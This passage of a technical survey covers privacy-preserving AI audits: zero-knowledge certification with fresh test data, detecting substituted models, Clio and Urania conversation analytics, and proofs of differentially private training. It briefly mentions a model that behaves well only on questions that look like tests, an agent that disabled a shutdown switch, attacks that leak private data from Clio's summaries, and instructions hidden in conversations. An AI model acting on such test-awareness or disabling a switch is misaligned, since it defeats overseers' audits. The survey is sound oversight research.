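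An auditor cannot satisfy step 2 by picking random questions from a public benchmark. The provider could have prepared for the whole benchmark, so the certificate would cover only the model's behaviour on that benchmark. Choosing the questions after the model is fixed also matters when the weights are public. The auditor then doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, but still needs questions that the model's developer has not seen.

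### How many fresh examples

Suppose the auditor wants to pass any model with a true error of at most t. It chooses a margin δ and passes a model if its error on n sampled examples is at most t + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a true error of at most t fails with probability at most e^(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error above t + 2δ passes.

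With t at 5 per cent and δ at 2 percentage points, the auditor solves e^(−2n × 0.02²) = 0.01 and gets n = ln(100)/0.0008, or about 5,760 examples. The model passes if it gets at most 403 of them wrong, or 7 per cent. The auditor can then certify that the true error is at most 9 per cent, two points above the pass mark, because a model with a higher true error would pass at most 1 per cent of the time. A model with a true error between 5 and 9 per cent may pass or fail.

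Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples. The last column of the table is based on a proving time of 53 seconds per text, which Liang and colleagues estimated for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Margin δ | Examples for a 1% chance of error | Examples for a 0.1% chance | Proving time for the 1% column, one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 920 | about 1,380 | 14 hours |
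| 2 points | about 5,760 | about 8,640 | 3.5 days |
| 1 point | about 23,000 | about 34,500 | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 points | about 92,100 | about 138,000 | 8 weeks |

Luck and colleagues use a slightly more cautious form of the inequality. They suggest 10,000 examples for a two-point margin or 40,000 for a one-point margin, which keeps both kinds of error below 0.1 per cent. For error rates as low as those in the insurance example, an exact binomial calculation reduces the number of examples needed from 5,760 to about 1,100.

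Comparing groups of people takes more data. Demographic parity requires a model to give a favourable answer equally often to two groups. The same method can certify that the gap between the two rates is at most t + 4δ, provided the sample includes enough people from the smaller group. With a two-point margin and a 1 per cent chance of error, the auditor needs about 7,500 people from that group. If one person in ten belongs to it, a random sample needs about 75,000 people.

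A two-point margin is too coarse for rare harms, so the auditor would do better to require no failures in the test cases and apply the rule of three. That rule also assumes that the provider fixed the model before anyone drew the cases.

### Why a test set works only once

Suppose a model fails the audit and the provider retrains it after seeing the 5,760 test questions. If the auditor asks the same questions again, the new model is not independent of the test.

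An auditor can use one test set for several models if the provider commits to all of them before seeing any questions. With 100 models, the chance that at least one bad model passes is at most 100 times the chance for a single model, so about 11,500 examples are enough to keep that chance to 1 per cent or less.

If the provider sees the questions before committing to a model, the bound has to cover every model the provider could choose in response. A model with 1.1 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(17.6 billion) possible settings. By the same calculation, covering all of them would require about 15 trillion questions, so in practice the auditor needs new questions for each new commitment.

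Scores alone can reveal enough about a test set for developers to fit their models to it. In Kaggle's data-analysis competitions, only the organisers have the test set, but entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard and can submit again. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that entries often do significantly worse on a test set used only once than on the reused one. It proposes using differential privacy to make each published score depend very little on any single test example, so that models built from those scores cannot fit the examples closely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies this idea to create a reusable test set, which analysts can consult only through an algorithm that limits what they learn. The method cannot protect a test set in the protocol of Luck and colleagues, because the provider receives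 the questions themselves.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing a model without revealing it, and found six at least partly exposed.

Three of the six prove accuracy: a 2020 system for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for several older machine-learning methods. The papers do not specify that the provider must commit to its model before seeing the test data, and they suggest that public datasets could be used. All three systems are easy to repair, because their proofs can serve as step 3 of the new protocol.

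In the other three exposed schemes, the provider chooses the data. Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree is fair on the provider's training data, and assumes that the provider commits to those data honestly. In P2NIA, the provider generates a synthetic test set and reports the model's answers without proving that they came from the model. Confidential-DPproof certifies that the provider followed a differentially private training procedure. It uses no test set, so fresh test data cannot fix this weakness.

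The remaining three avoid the problem in different ways. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), the provider first commits to its weights. The customer then publishes a hash of the test set, which prevents it from swapping in harder questions later. Both deposit money with a third party before the customer reveals the questions. A provider that then refuses to prove the agreed accuracy loses its deposit, so it cannot collect test questions for free.

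FairProof gives each customer a certificate that the model treats similar people similarly in that customer's case. This requires no test set, but it provides no evidence before deployment and is slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) puts FairProof's proving time at about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters.

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH, a scheme that audits the model on the queries customers send. The provider signs each answer, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of the query and the answer, which reveals neither. Later, the provider proves that the recorded answers meet the fairness limit, and that the committed model produced a random sample of them. The size of this sample hardly depends on the total number of queries. If the provider used another model for 1 per cent of queries, an auditor making 300 random checks would have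 a 5 per cent chance of missing it. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the audit took just under 10 seconds per query on average. Franzese and colleagues assume that the provider, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that the provider cannot invent customers.

These three schemes resist the problem, but their guarantees cover only the test set or the queries received so far. An auditor has to add a sampling argument like the one above to draw any conclusions about future cases.

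### Tying the certificate to the model in use

A certificate is of little use if the provider then serves a different model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the audited services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. In the fourth step of the protocol, the provider attaches to each answer a proof that the certified model produced it, as in Wang's design for DeepSeek-V3. Proving every answer would take far too much computation for a large model with millions of users.

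*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires proofs for only a small random share of answers. With every answer, the provider sends a commitment to some of the values the model computed while producing it. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove how far the committed values are from those the certified model would compute at full precision. Small differences are normal on graphics chips, so the auditor looks for answers with too many large differences.

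This check flagged at least 42 per cent of answers when the provider had substituted a much smaller model, but between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent when the provider had only reduced the numerical precision. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its queries and the check catches one bad answer in 100, auditing about 3,000 queries will reveal the cheating with 95 per cent probability. Guo and colleagues report that recording the values slows the service by at most about 1 per cent. The check itself, which their prototype runs in a secure enclave, takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer. A zero-knowledge version would probably take longer.

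The method assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor and that it cheats on at least 10 per cent of queries. Guo and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that a provider that cheats to save money has to do it often. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead treats substitution on a small share of requests as the economically relevant case, because it saves money and leaves most answers untouched. If the provider cheats on one query in 1,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 queries instead of 3,000. A provider that uses a less cautious model for a few important customers might cheat even more rarely.

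### What fresh test data leave open

The certificate covers the distribution that the auditor sampled, which may differ from the one in deployment. Suppose the auditor has certified a true error of at most 9 per cent, but a fifth of real requests are in languages missing from the audit. The model could be wrong on all of those, so the error in deployment could reach 27 per cent. The distribution can also change after the audit, as users find new uses for the model. A low average error also does not protect a secret from someone who searches for a prompt that reveals it.

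If the provider commits to a model before the test questions are chosen, it cannot fit the weights to those questions. But the model may still behave well only when a question looks like a test. The guarantee covers such a model if the auditor samples real user requests and runs them with the same standing instructions and tools as in deployment, because the input then contains no sign of a test. Safety tests can rarely rely on this kind of sampling, because the situations that matter most are uncommon. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a serious attack, a random sample of 5,760 has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing one. The auditor therefore has to write such cases, and the certificate then covers cases that a model may be able to recognise as tests.

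As in most zero-knowledge audits, the provider also sees every question. This does little harm with insurance claims, but questions about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves, and the auditor has to write a new set for the next audit. If the questions leaked before the provider committed to a model, the guarantee would be lost altogether. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol.

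They suggest three ways to cope. Auditors could keep collecting fresh data, which is expensive when experts have to write and label each case. They could hide the questions with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. This would add to the computation needed for the proof. Evaluators of a Gemini model used secure hardware to hide their questions. Or auditors could test continuously on real user data, which needs no secret questions but requires access to information about users' conversations.

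## Reading users' conversations for safety problems under differential privacy

Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a model continuously on real user data. Conversations from ordinary use can show harms that no test writer thought of, but the users did not expect an auditor to read them. Some AI companies therefore let software read the conversations and release only summaries of large groups of them. Anthropic's system, Clio, relies on several filters and gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Google's system, Urania, guarantees differential privacy but loses detail.

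### Clio: large groups and layered filters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which AI models do the reading:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user set, and leaves out private information.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups them.
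3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Willison reports a goal of at least 1,000 users behind each cluster.
4. A model writes a title and a short description of each remaining cluster, again without private information.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio identified the topic category of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94 per cent accuracy. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. They say formal privacy guarantees are difficult because Clio produces rich free-text descriptions. Its privacy depends largely on models following instructions.

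Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated spam network, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also showed that the company's safety filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, fewer than 5 per cent of the clusters in each study.

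Two experiments show how such summaries can leak. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted secret strings in synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they revealed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations to its data. They knew a synthetic patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. With the most vulnerable models, they recovered it for up to 65 per cent of patients and were almost never wrong. With Claude models, the attack named a disease for 17 per cent of patients, always correctly. In a related test, the model that checks for private information flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease.

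The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2 per cent of patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that planting conversations is impractical, because an attacker would not know the sampling period in advance and most planted conversations would miss the sample. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. But their audit assumed an attacker with only the published data, so it did not test the attack that Annamalai and colleagues describe.

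### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, keep Clio's idea of clustering summaries but protect the output with noise:

1. A model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and an embedding model turns the sentence into numbers.
2. A differentially private clustering algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters. An ordinary algorithm might place a centre right next to one unusual conversation, and the noise in the private version limits this. The system then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and keeps the assignments secret.
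3. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and skips clusters whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. For each remaining cluster, the system draws a random sample of conversations. A model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to every count and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model that sees only these keywords writes the cluster's title and description.

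Suppose a cluster contains requests for help with malicious software. In a sample of 400 conversations, the model picks "security" 310 times, "Python" 240 times and "malware" 150 times. One conversation can change five counts by 1 each, so with ε = 1 for this step the noise scale is 5, and the noise changes each count by less than about 15 in 95 per cent of cases. The order of the three keywords will almost certainly stay the same. In a cluster of 12 conversations, keywords that nobody used could easily outrank the real ones.

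The final model cannot reveal a phone number from a conversation, because phone numbers are not on the keyword list. The list must not leak anything either, so the provider can build it from public conversations, or from private ones with a method that keeps only words whose noisy count is high enough.

### Where the privacy budget goes

Liu and colleagues prove that Urania's total privacy loss is at most

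ε = ε_cluster + ε_size + ε_keywords,

with one term each for choosing the centres, counting the conversations and counting the keywords. If the provider builds the keyword list from private conversations, that adds a fourth term.

The first step uses none of the privacy budget, because it handles each conversation separately and releases nothing. The keyword step uses ε_keywords in total, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. The final summaries use no additional budget, because the model writes them only from keywords that are already differentially private. This holds even if the model makes mistakes or a user hides instructions to it in a conversation. Those instructions could influence the keywords for that conversation, but the conversation's text would never reach the model that writes the summary.

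The proof does not account for the fact that, if the sample in step 4 has a fixed size, adding one conversation to the cluster can push another out of the sample. Up to ten keyword counts can then change instead of five, which in the worst case doubles the privacy loss for this step. The provider can fix this by including each conversation independently with a fixed probability, so that one person's conversation never displaces another's.

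### How much detail survives

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal guarantee, and measured how many of that system's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. They also asked an AI judge which of two summaries described a conversation better. The totals in the table include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

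| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics retained | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 91% | Not tested |

Even the strictest of these settings, ε = 5, gives weak privacy protection by the usual standards, because one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, mainly because the private algorithm placed many centres far from any conversations.

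The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored the summaries separately. One user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An auditor could miss a specific harm in the same way if the keyword list has no word for it.

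Liu and colleagues measured leakage by running both systems on sets of 100 synthetic conversations. Half of the sets included one sensitive medical conversation, and the researchers tried to tell from the summaries which sets these were. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a run with the sensitive conversation gets a higher suspicion score than a run without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 for the other system. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically shifts an AUC by about 0.04, so this is weak evidence that the systems differ.

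Annamalai and colleagues ran a stronger test. Against Clio, every disease that their attack named was correct. Against Urania, 15 to 51 per cent were correct at ε = 25, depending on the model, and 58 to 100 per cent at ε = 50. Noise therefore gave protection that the model-based check had not, but a large enough ε removes most of it.

### From the experiment to Google's own data

Google has since used Urania on real conversations at a much stricter setting. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4 per cent.

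Random sampling helps achieve such a small value. If the provider includes each conversation with probability q and keeps the selection secret, the privacy loss falls from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). When q is 1 per cent, for example, sampling reduces a privacy loss of 1.6 to just under 0.04.

Besides clustering, the study had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove a person from a picture. Noisy averages of the answers showed how common each feature was, with some published rates as low as 0.4 per cent. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how often users request fake intimate pictures of real people, although the study itself was not about safety. The method would miss some cases because the system reads only text, and a user can upload two photographs and write "make this look like this".

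*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a Google successor to Urania, is for analysts who know their questions in advance. It sorts conversations into categories and releases a synthetic table with similar statistics. At ε = 1, an AI agent that saw only this table correctly answered 63 per cent of factual questions about a public set of conversations, compared with 6 per cent when it saw only Urania's output. The test favours SHIP, which was built for such questions, whereas Urania is meant for open exploration.

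A category discovered in the data appears only if its noisy count passes a threshold, so rare categories disappear, which is a problem for safety. To address this, SHIP also asks a model to suggest categories from general knowledge. An auditor can likewise name a harm in advance without any loss of privacy, because the name does not come from anyone's conversation, but the count still needs noise.

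### A harm by five people and a harm by 5,000

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and an auditor wants to know how many of them got help with a particular kind of fraud. Each person counts at most once, and ε is 0.1, so the noise added to the count has scale 10. The auditor raises an alarm if the published count is above 23, which would happen 5 per cent of the time even if no user had got such help.

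| People who got help | Published count, 95% of the time | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 to 30 | 5% |
| 5 | −25 to 35 | 8% |
| 50 | 20 to 80 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 | practically 100% |

The noise changes a count of 5,000 people by less than 1 per cent, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from a count of five, however they analyse the published figure. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 guarantees that five people together can raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. An alarm that goes off 5 per cent of the time without their data can therefore go off at most 8.2 per cent of the time with it.

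If the auditor chose ε = 1 instead, a similar alarm would detect the five people 97 per cent of the time, but each of them would have less protection. Searching for many harms at once makes detection harder. With 1,000 categories and ε = 0.1, the cutoff has to rise to about 92 to keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.05. The auditor would then need about 115 cases in a category to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

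Mistakes by the model that labels the conversations can distort the counts more than the noise does. If it wrongly labels one harmless user in 1,000 as a fraudster, it adds about 1,000 false cases per million users. Five real cases then look like 1,005, and 5,000 look like 6,000. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check their labels against the conversations, because nobody was allowed to read them. Anthropic let its outside researchers practise on a public dataset, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic also warns in its appendix that a question such as "What went wrong in this conversation?" will lead the model to report a problem in every conversation unless it can answer "nothing".

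Trends are often more reliable than levels, because a constant labelling error cancels out when the auditor compares two months. If the number of real cases rises from 5,000 to 5,600 after a new model comes out, noise of scale 10 on each count changes the difference by less than about 41 with 95 per cent probability, so the auditor can clearly see the increase. However, people who appear in both months have twice the privacy loss.

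### Why the method cannot find one dangerous conversation

A single run can refute a safety property, but differential privacy keeps any single conversation from changing the published result much. At ε = 0.1, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have at most a 5.5 per cent chance of detecting one conversation in which the agent disabled the switch. A noisy count near zero from a provider is therefore evidence that such events are rare, but not that they never happen.

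Clio's standard design has a similar limit, because it drops small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

An auditor who needs individual cases must either get access to the conversations under strict controls or rely on the provider to search them. Differentially private counts can help direct that search. For example, a rise in one category might justify asking authorised staff to read a sample of its conversations. The original privacy guarantee would not cover what they find, so the auditor and provider should agree in advance who may read the conversations and what they may report.

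### Protection per conversation and per user

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, both in the paper and in Google's study of image requests. The privacy losses from one person's conversations add up. At ε = 0.04 per conversation, someone with 250 conversations in the data has a total loss of up to ε = 10, so the guarantee is weakest for the people with the most conversations, who may have told the chatbot the most about themselves. Liu and colleagues leave per-user protection to future work.

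The usual way to protect users is to limit how many conversations each one can contribute to a count. A higher limit requires more noise, while a limit of one keeps the noise scale at 10 but hides repeated misuse. If one person asks for help with fraud 5,000 times, per-conversation protection gives a published count close to 5,000, just as if 5,000 people had each asked once. With per-user protection and a limit of one, that person adds only 1 to the count, which is too little to distinguish from the noise.

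An auditor should count users to measure how many people a harm affects, but needs to count conversations to measure how often the model gives harmful help. Counting conversations means accepting either more noise or a weaker privacy guarantee for heavy users.

Google has also built a system with per-user privacy protection. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it processes data from people's devices inside secure enclaves, where a model labels each record. Analysts receive only noisy counts. Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026 give ε = 1 per user for the step that discovers the labels. The enclave also hides the raw data from the provider's staff, which noise alone cannot do. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect the code that processes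 the data.

In practice, protection per user usually means protection per account. A person who spreads 5,000 requests over 1,000 accounts counts as 1,000 users, so noise of scale 10 would not hide a large network of automated accounts like the one Clio found. The same noise would also protect an honest person less if they use separate accounts for work and private life.

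## Checking that a model was trained with differential privacy

A provider may train its next model on users' conversations, and that model could repeat a phone number or a medical detail to a stranger. The provider can limit this with differential privacy, which involves adding noise during training. But the noise lowers accuracy, and outsiders cannot see whether the provider added it. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that a provider might skip the noise deliberately, or fail to add it properly because of a hard-to-detect bug. An auditor can ask for a proof that the training followed the rules, or attack the finished model to measure how much it leaks.

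### How DP-SGD limits one example's influence

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Like ordinary training, it uses gradients, lists of numbers that show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
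4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to change the weights.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

Clipping gives the total a known sensitivity. Adding or removing one example moves it by at most C, however unusual the example is.

Simply adding up the ε of each step greatly overstates the total loss. A common alternative, Rényi accounting, tracks a cost for every order α above 1. Without random batches, the cost of T steps is Tα/(2σ²), and

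ε = the minimum over α of [Tα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)].

For σ = 20, 100 steps and δ = 10^−5, this gives ε of about 2.5, while adding up the ε of each step gives about 24. Choosing batches at random lowers the privacy loss further, because an example does not affect a step if it is outside that step's batch.

### What the provider proves at each step

With Confidential-DPproof, the provider first commits to its training data. It agrees with the auditor on the clipping limit, the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps, then proves in zero knowledge that it carried out every step correctly. The auditor calculates ε from the agreed settings.

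*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider makes a proof for each training step. The proof shows that the examples belong to the committed dataset, and that the provider correctly calculated, clipped and averaged their gradients, generated the noise and updated the weights. Each proof also covers the one before it, so a final proof of about 4 kilobytes covers the whole run. Anyone can check this proof, whereas a Confidential-DPproof certificate convinces only the auditor who took part.

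VeriDP's protocol does not include a proof that the provider picked each batch at random. A provider could therefore put one person's example in every batch, giving that person less protection than the calculated ε implies. Confidential-DPproof makes the provider use random numbers to shuffle the data before cutting them into batches. However, its ε calculation assumes that each example enters each batch independently, so the calculated ε does not strictly apply to the run. Shamsabadi and colleagues say they could add independent selection with negligible overhead.

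VeriDP also lists the weights before each training step as public, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues say the protocol hides the model's parameters. Making them public does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the usual analysis of DP-SGD already assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. But a provider that wants to keep its weights secret would have to change the protocol.

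### Noise that neither side can choose

A provider that could choose the noise would choose very little. If the auditor chose it, the auditor could subtract it and learn about the training data. In Confidential-DPproof, they therefore create a random seed together:

1. The provider picks a secret string of bits, k, and commits to it.
2. The auditor picks a random string, r, and sends it to the provider.
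3. The seed s has a 1 wherever k and r differ and a 0 wherever they match. If k is 1011 and r is 0110, s is 1101.

The provider fixed k before seeing r, so it cannot control the seed, and the auditor does not know k, so it cannot work out the seed. The provider then proves that it derived all the noise from the seed. The Box–Muller transform turns two random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 into a normally distributed value, √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂). For u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.95, which the provider multiplies by σC.

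VeriDP needs no auditor at this stage, because the provider calculates r itself by hashing its commitment to k together with details of the training step. But the provider can try many values of k in private, train a model with each, and publish only the commitment to the value that gave the best model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest including a value from a public source of randomness in the hash, which prevents this if the random value appears after the provider has published its commitment.

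The noise in VeriDP's prototype may also be too coarse. The prototype takes sines and cosines from a table of only 256 angles, and each pair of noise values shares one angle. An attacker who sees the weights before and after a step could guess the batch, subtract its gradient and check whether what remains fits those angles. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that rounding errors add only a negligible amount to δ, but this test could work even if the error in each value is small.

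### What the proofs cost

| System | Model | Time to prove or verify |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression on image features (CIFAR-10) | About 100 hours for 225 steps |
| VeriDP | Small image network, 0.42 million parameters (MNIST) | 0.34 to 0.36 seconds per example |
| VeriDP | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters (CIFAR-10) | 8.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |

The 100-hour run produced a model with 91 per cent accuracy and an ε of 0.55. Stopping after four hours gave 80 per cent accuracy and an ε of 0.18. Shamsabadi and colleagues limited the computation by training only a simple classifier on features from a larger network that others had trained on public images.

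VeriDP's times are for one processor core. At about 8.4 seconds per example, proving a single pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take nearly five days, and training normally needs many passes. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters would take about 14 minutes per example, or about 26 years for a million examples. More cores would shorten this, but Xia and colleagues identify memory as VeriDP's main limit. Checking a proof usually takes only 2 to 6 milliseconds.

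For some simple models, the auditor does not need a proof of every training step. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) studies convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a false minimum of the error. The provider trains in about log₂(n) phases for n examples. In each phase, it finds weights close to the minimum for part of the data, proves that the gradient there is almost zero, and adds noise. The proofs together cover only n gradients, however many steps training took.

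Verification with Bell and colleagues' method took about three hours on a laptop for the 60,000 images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They give Confidential-DPproof's time on MNIST as about 100 hours, for roughly 225,000 gradients. The comparison is approximate because their model only decides whether a digit is a zero. Their method does not work for whole neural networks, but a provider could use it to train the last layer of one.

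Secure hardware may be faster. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a secure enclave on the main processor monitors DP-SGD on ordinary graphics chips, with modest overhead. The auditor then has to trust the enclave.

### From a membership test to a lower bound on epsilon

An auditor can also measure leakage without a proof. Suppose the auditor writes a distinctive example and has the provider train 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it. The auditor then applies a membership test, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether the example was in its training data. The test is positive for 300 of the models trained with the example and 20 of the others, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 30 per cent and its false positive rate (FPR) is 2 per cent.

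Differential privacy limits how far apart these rates can be. Applying its definition to the set of models for which the test answers "yes" gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

With a δ of 10^−5, the estimated lower bound on ε is ln(0.3/0.02), or about 2.7. The auditor also has to allow for chance in the measured rates. With 95 per cent confidence, the true positive rate is at least 27.2 per cent and the false positive rate is at most 3.1 per cent, which lowers the bound to about 2.2.

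This refutes a claim that ε is 1 but is consistent with a claim that ε is 8. It does not confirm the second claim, because a better test might expose more leakage. The number of runs also limits the lower bound an auditor can establish. Even if the test were right for all 2,000 models, the lower bound would be only about 5.6, and a procedure that published its training data could produce the same result. In one audit that Shamsabadi and colleagues cite, the measured value was 1.6 and the theoretical upper bound was 8.

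### Auditing with one training run

Training a large model thousands of times is impractical, so a one-run audit tests many examples in a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each marked example to decide whether to include it in the training data. The provider then trains the model, and the auditor guesses which marked examples were included. The auditor can skip any it is unsure about.

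If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73 per cent for ε = 1. If the auditor gets 160 of 200 guesses right, the 80 per cent success rate corresponds to an ε of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Allowing for chance, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least about 1.1.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that such an audit can fall far short of the true ε, even with the best possible guesses. They give three examples of procedures with no privacy guarantee at all:

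- A procedure publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about one example and nothing about the others, so most guesses are coin flips.
- A procedure publishes the whole dataset 1 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. The auditor's expected success rate is 50.5 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of 0.02.
- A procedure publishes only whether the number of 1s in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other bits could work out the last one, but the auditor does not know them.

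The last problem, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, matters especially for DP-SGD because each step mixes the gradients of many examples. They propose ways to reduce it, including an audit that adapts as it proceeds. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that audits of DP-SGD are still far from being both efficient and close to the true ε.

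### Auditing a model after release

An outside auditor may have no access to training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares examples known to be in the training data with examples known not to be. For a language model, these could be Wikipedia pages from before and after the training date.

The known training examples and the examples they are compared with may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the training examples are books from before 2020 and the others are from after 2023, a classifier can tell them apart by vocabulary and topic. A naive audit would then report a leak even if the model had learned nothing from its training data.

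Cebere and colleagues estimate how likely each example is to be in the training data from its content alone. Suppose this probability is 80 per cent for some texts, or odds of 4 to 1. If the model was trained with ε = 1 and δ = 0, access to it can multiply these odds by at most e, to about 10.9 to 1. Guessing that these texts were in the training data would then be right at most 92 per cent of the time, so even a success rate of 85 per cent would not refute the claim that the model was trained with this level of privacy.

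With these corrections, the method gave useful lower bounds for an image classifier and for GPT-2-small. It needs an accurate estimate of how the two sets differ, and its bounds are weak if the sets barely overlap. But it also works on models trained without differential privacy, for which a provider has no DP-SGD run to prove.

### Combining a proof with a measurement

A proof of correct training gives an upper bound on ε, and a membership test gives a lower bound. If a provider proves that ε is at most 3 and an audit finds that it is at least 1.1, the true value is between 1.1 and 3. If the audit instead finds that ε is at least 4, there is probably an error in the proof, the ε calculation or the audit's assumptions. An auditor who can insert marked examples into the training data therefore has reason to do so even when the provider supplies a proof.

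More testing cannot replace the proof. Bell and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a provider can build a training service that passes every black-box privacy audit but gives no privacy guarantee.

### Data outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the data in the commitment. A provider could train a model on private conversations without noise, then use the resulting weights as the starting point for a certified run on public text. In VeriDP, the provider commits to the starting weights but does not have to prove how it obtained them. Users could ask for proof that their records are in the committed dataset, but this would not show that the provider had never used them elsewhere.

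The provider can also change the data before committing to them. Shamsabadi and colleagues give the example of sharing information across data points. If the provider adds one person's phone number to 1,000 other records, clipping limits the influence of each record but not the person's total influence. Even without manipulation, people who contribute many examples have less protection. The same is true of Urania, because its guarantee applies per conversation.

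A provider may also train many models with different settings and release the most accurate one. This choice depends on the private data, so it can reveal information that the released model's certificate does not cover. Abdolmaleki and colleagues state that VeriDP does not certify the choice of settings, and Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can verify private tuning efficiently.

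## Double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model in secure hardware

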